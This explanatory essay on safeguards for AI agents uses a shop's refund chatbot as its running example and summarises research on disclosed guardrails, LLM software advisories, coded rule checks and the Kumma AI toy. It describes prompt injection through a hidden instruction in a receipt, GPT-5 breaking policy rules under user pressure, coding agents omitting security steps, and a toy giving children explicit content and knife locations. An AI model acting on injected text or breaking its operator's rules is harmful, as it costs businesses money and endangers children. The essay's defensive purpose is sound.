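Content filters check text, so they offer less protection once a model can do more than write. The shoe shop's refund chatbot is an agent because it can also use the payment system.

### How a refund agent pays the wrong person

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions the developer makes available to the model. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot for her $80 back, the model might call one tool to look up her order, read the result, and call another to issue the refund. The shop's software then moves the money, and the chatbot tells her it is on its way.

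Suppose a customer asks for a refund on shoes she never sent back. A content filter would find nothing to flag, and the request to the payment system would look the same as an honest customer's. Only the warehouse's records would show that the shoes weren't returned, so the shop needs a check that consults them.

A customer could also attach a receipt containing hidden instructions for the model to refund every order on the account. This is prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material the model reads. The shop can limit the damage in several ways, though none protects against everything.

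| Measure | In the refund agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can open only the logged-in customer's orders and can refund only the card that paid | It refunds her for shoes she kept |
| Isolation | The agent opens attachments in a separate environment that cannot reach the payment system | Text from the attachment still misleads the model |
| Confirmation | A member of staff approves any refund above $100 | Forty wrong refunds of $95 cost the shop $3,800 |
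| Explicit rule | The payment system rejects a refund until the warehouse has scanned the parcel | The parcel contains a brick |

Anthropic's advice to keep a model's permissions narrow covers the first row. A vendor can also supply an approval button or an isolated environment, but the shop has to decide which refunds need approval and which records the agent may open.

### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

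*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) records which safety measures the makers of 30 prominent agents describe publicly. The researchers started with 95 candidates suggested by AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, make changes through tools and handle varied work. It also had to be available to the public, usable without programming skills, and either popular or made by a large or prominent company.

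Twelve of the 30 are chat products with tools, such as Claude Code, and five mainly operate a web browser or another device. The other 13 are enterprise platforms where businesses set up agents for work such as sales and customer support.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and emergency stops, and a colleague checked every entry. They relied on public documents and some demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

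The researchers found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents. They found documented isolation for another nine, mostly programming tools and browser agents. Documentation for seven of the 13 enterprise agents described guardrails that customers could set up, but not isolation.

Makers of consumer agents build in protections more often than makers of agent-building platforms do. ChatGPT's agent, for example, asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Agent-building platforms, including Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules, and their makers publish little about built-in protections. A business that builds a refund agent on such a platform may therefore have to find, choose and configure its own safeguards. Some businesses may not do so, just as some web programmers in Finifter and Wagner's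 study did not use an opt-in feature for storing passwords securely.

Staufer and colleagues also found that enterprise vendors present safety mainly as compliance and data security. HubSpot, which sells an agent platform called Breeze, lists certifications and compliance with privacy laws. It reports that an outside firm tested Breeze's security, but publishes neither the method nor the results. The shop can learn very little from a data-handling certificate about whether its agent will refund the wrong order.

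HubSpot restricts what Breeze agents do mainly through tool permissions and user roles. Actions require approval by default, but customers can change this setting, and agents that start automatically can run without approval. This idea of safety is narrow and has little to do with filtering content. A developer who learned about safety from HubSpot might think first of who can see which records.

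Missing documentation does not prove that a safeguard is missing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. A company may keep a safeguard secret to avoid helping attackers. Isolation may also matter less for an agent whose tools reach only a company's own records, and the researchers describe Breeze's focus on internal databases as a natural sandbox. An agent that issues refunds is riskier because it can send money out of the company.

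If customers don't know which protections a platform includes, their programmers might build ones it already has or rely on ones it lacks. Across all 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. The gap was larger for enterprise agents (66% of entries) than for chat products (44%), so the businesses that have to configure their own safeguards also have the least information to work from.

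The index describes agents as of 31 December 2025, and some makers have probably published more since. It also leaves out agents built for a single kind of work, so the shop's refund agent would not qualify, though the platform it runs on might.

### Flaws in the software underneath

A refund agent with sensible permissions still depends on software that other people wrote. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied security advisories, which are public notices of software flaws. They searched GitHub's database for terms related to language models and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. After reviewing the 133 affected packages by hand, they kept 260 advisories about packages that run language models or often support them. Two of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 100.

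They found only familiar kinds of coding flaws, most commonly injection, in which a program treats text from an outsider as a command. If the shop's order lookup pastes whatever order number it receives into a database command, an attacker who gets the model to pass on a few extra words could retrieve every customer's order. Web programmers have long known how to prevent this, and the same precautions work when the text comes from a model.

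The researchers also labelled the sample using a list of ten risks that OWASP, a software security organisation, identifies in language-model applications. An advisory could have several labels.

| Risk | Advisories (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in outside components, models or data | 44 |
| Giving the model more authority than it needs | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 17 |
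| Uncontrolled use of computing resources | 17 |
| Using the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Tampering with training or stored data | 7 |

Ten of the 18 advisories on prompt injection also involved excessive authority. In these cases, an attacker's text can change what the model does, and the surrounding software lets the model do something harmful. A filter that detects manipulation addresses only the first problem. Narrower permissions limit the damage even when the filter misses an attack.

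The high count for outside components partly reflects the choice of sample, because every advisory concerned a package that other developers install. The advisories cover only security flaws, so they cannot show whether insecure code is more common than offensive replies. Many of the flaws may never have hurt anyone. But about two-thirds of the 295 advisories were rated high or critical in severity, and about a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data. The shop's programmers should therefore follow advisories for the packages they use, which is a separate task from checking what the chatbot says.

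### Rules written in code

The shop's $100 limit is safer when the payment software enforces it than when it is only written in the model's instructions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how far symbolic guardrails can keep an agent to its rules. These guardrails are ordinary program code that tests an exact condition. In one example, an airline agent may cancel a ticket only if the ticket belongs to the person asking.

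A developer can enforce a rule this way only if someone has stated it precisely. The researchers reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents and found that 49 gave the agent no safety rules. Another 19 gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. If a shop tells its agent to "issue refunds responsibly," that instruction is also too vague to enforce this way.

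The researchers then took the written policies for an airline agent and an in-car voice assistant, and had AI models write one for an agent that handles medical records. Of the 126 requirements that applied to the agents' behaviour, ordinary code could enforce 93 (74%). All but five of these needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool request before carrying it out or making the user confirm an action. Code could enforce 86% of the requirements in the first two policies combined but 60% in the medical one, so the overall figure depends heavily on the choice of policies.

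They also ran each agent with and without the coded rules. In both conditions the agent had the full policy in its instructions, and another AI model played the user.

| Agent and model | Tasks that broke a rule without coded checks | Tasks completed without coded checks | Tasks completed with coded checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
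| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

GPT-5 broke a rule in at least 20% of tasks, even though it had been given all the rules. On 50 medical tasks where the user tried to make it break a rule, it did so 62% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but a shop that relies on instructions alone would still risk losing money when the model didn't follow them.

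With the coded checks, no task broke the rules they covered. The design guarantees this, because the code rejects every request that breaks one of those rules. Some of the violations in the table are debatable, because the researchers counted a task as a violation if the agent could not supply information that a check required, such as the customer's ID.

More surprisingly, the checks did not make the agents less useful. All four completion rates rose, though the airline agent's gains were small enough that they could be due to chance (for GPT-5, one extra task in 50). Hong and colleagues suggest that rejecting a request helps because the agent receives an error message with the reason and can try something else. If the payment system rejects a request because the warehouse has no record of the parcel, the refund agent can ask the customer for a tracking number.

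The checks take some work to write. The researchers left out ten of the medical rules because writing them required an expert, for example to list the right dosage units for each drug. Some requirements are also hard to define exactly. Under the airline's policy, the agent could not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, which is hard to check in code. The researchers suggest a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". That would be safe for the airline but would infuriate customers who ask in other words, such as "I want my money back".

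A check on payments also can't help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal sends no request to the payment system. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of omission in programming agents in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*. One agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login page but never made the server reject expired logins. The researchers used an AI model to identify the causes of security failures in working code from two agents. Among runs of the model GLM-5.3, 57% left out a necessary safety step and 30% included a forbidden action.

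Omissions are also hard to detect. In a separate set of tests, the best of 14 existing models found 49% of the missing steps, and a model that Feng and colleagues trained for the purpose found 58%. The shop's task is easier because it can specify in advance what the agent must do. It could check every refusal against the order record and send the case to staff if the shoes arrived on time. This would protect customers who lose money without complaining, but programmers who think guardrails only stop an agent from acting may never write such a check.

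### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker inside, made by FoloToy. It was one of four AI toys that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought for its annual safety report. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could choose another model. FoloToy gave no age range for the bear and, unlike the makers of two of the other toys, provided no setting for the user's age.

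*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the toy Kumma told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags around the house, sometimes while recommending that the child ask an adult. In short conversations, it usually gave a little information about drugs or sex and then changed the subject. In conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour, it discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and brought up new ones unprompted. It gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after the testers had switched it to a model from Mistral, so not every bad answer came from OpenAI's model.

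The testers were adults who deliberately pursued these subjects, and they acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. Their conversations show what Kumma could do but not how often it would do so in a family home. Results from the other toys suggest that a maker's choices matter. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket that also seems to rely partly on OpenAI, refused most of the same questions and kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, usually forgot each exchange before the next. This left little room for a conversation to escalate, so its short memory may have worked as a safety measure even though it doesn't filter content.

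OpenAI's rules already covered much of what went wrong. When the testers asked about toys, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require companies to "keep minors safe" and forbid exposing them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also said it gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. It did not allow children under 13 to use its models, yet toy makers were building them into products for children. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the toy makers had to use the detection tools or were using them.

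A developer could also have known that long conversations were a risk. In August 2025, three months before the report came out, OpenAI acknowledged in a public statement about ChatGPT that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A toy maker might easily have missed that statement.

The record does not show which of OpenAI's guidance FoloToy had read before it sold the Kumma bear, or whether it used the detection tools. A company could have shipped the same toy after reading all the guidance and ignoring it, or without reading any, so Kumma is not evidence that documentation narrowed anyone's idea of safety.

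The case gives some support to the rival view that default filters protect people from careless developers. OpenAI's moderation service covers sexual content, so a default filter might have stopped some of the worst conversations. It probably would not have stopped Kumma from saying where the knives were, because that answer is harmless to an adult and a general-purpose filter cannot detect that a child is asking. FoloToy knew that Kumma was a toy for children and could have blocked the subject.

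Michigan Public (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025, after the testers' findings came out. According to Checkbook's *Unsafe Toys*, FoloToy temporarily stopped all sales. Combs (2025) reported in December that the company had done an internal safety audit and changed the toy. OpenAI's own monitoring apparently did not lead it to act before a consumer group published the evidence.

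PIRG published more examples that December. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that Kumma, running on the smaller GPT-4o mini, defined a sexual term and explained how to light a match. PIRG may have recorded those conversations before FoloToy made its changes, so they do not show that the changes failed.

A year later, PIRG found similar faults in other toys. It tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, and two, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Both toys' filters again became less reliable as conversations went on. Kumma had been in the news for a year by then, so any toy maker who followed the industry had good reason to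 test long conversations.

Retailers may influence toy makers more than another warning would. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, reported on 3 December that Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing strict safety checks for those that remain. Toy makers who depend on Amazon now have a commercial reason to learn what it means by safe. Apple's review process had similar power over app developers.
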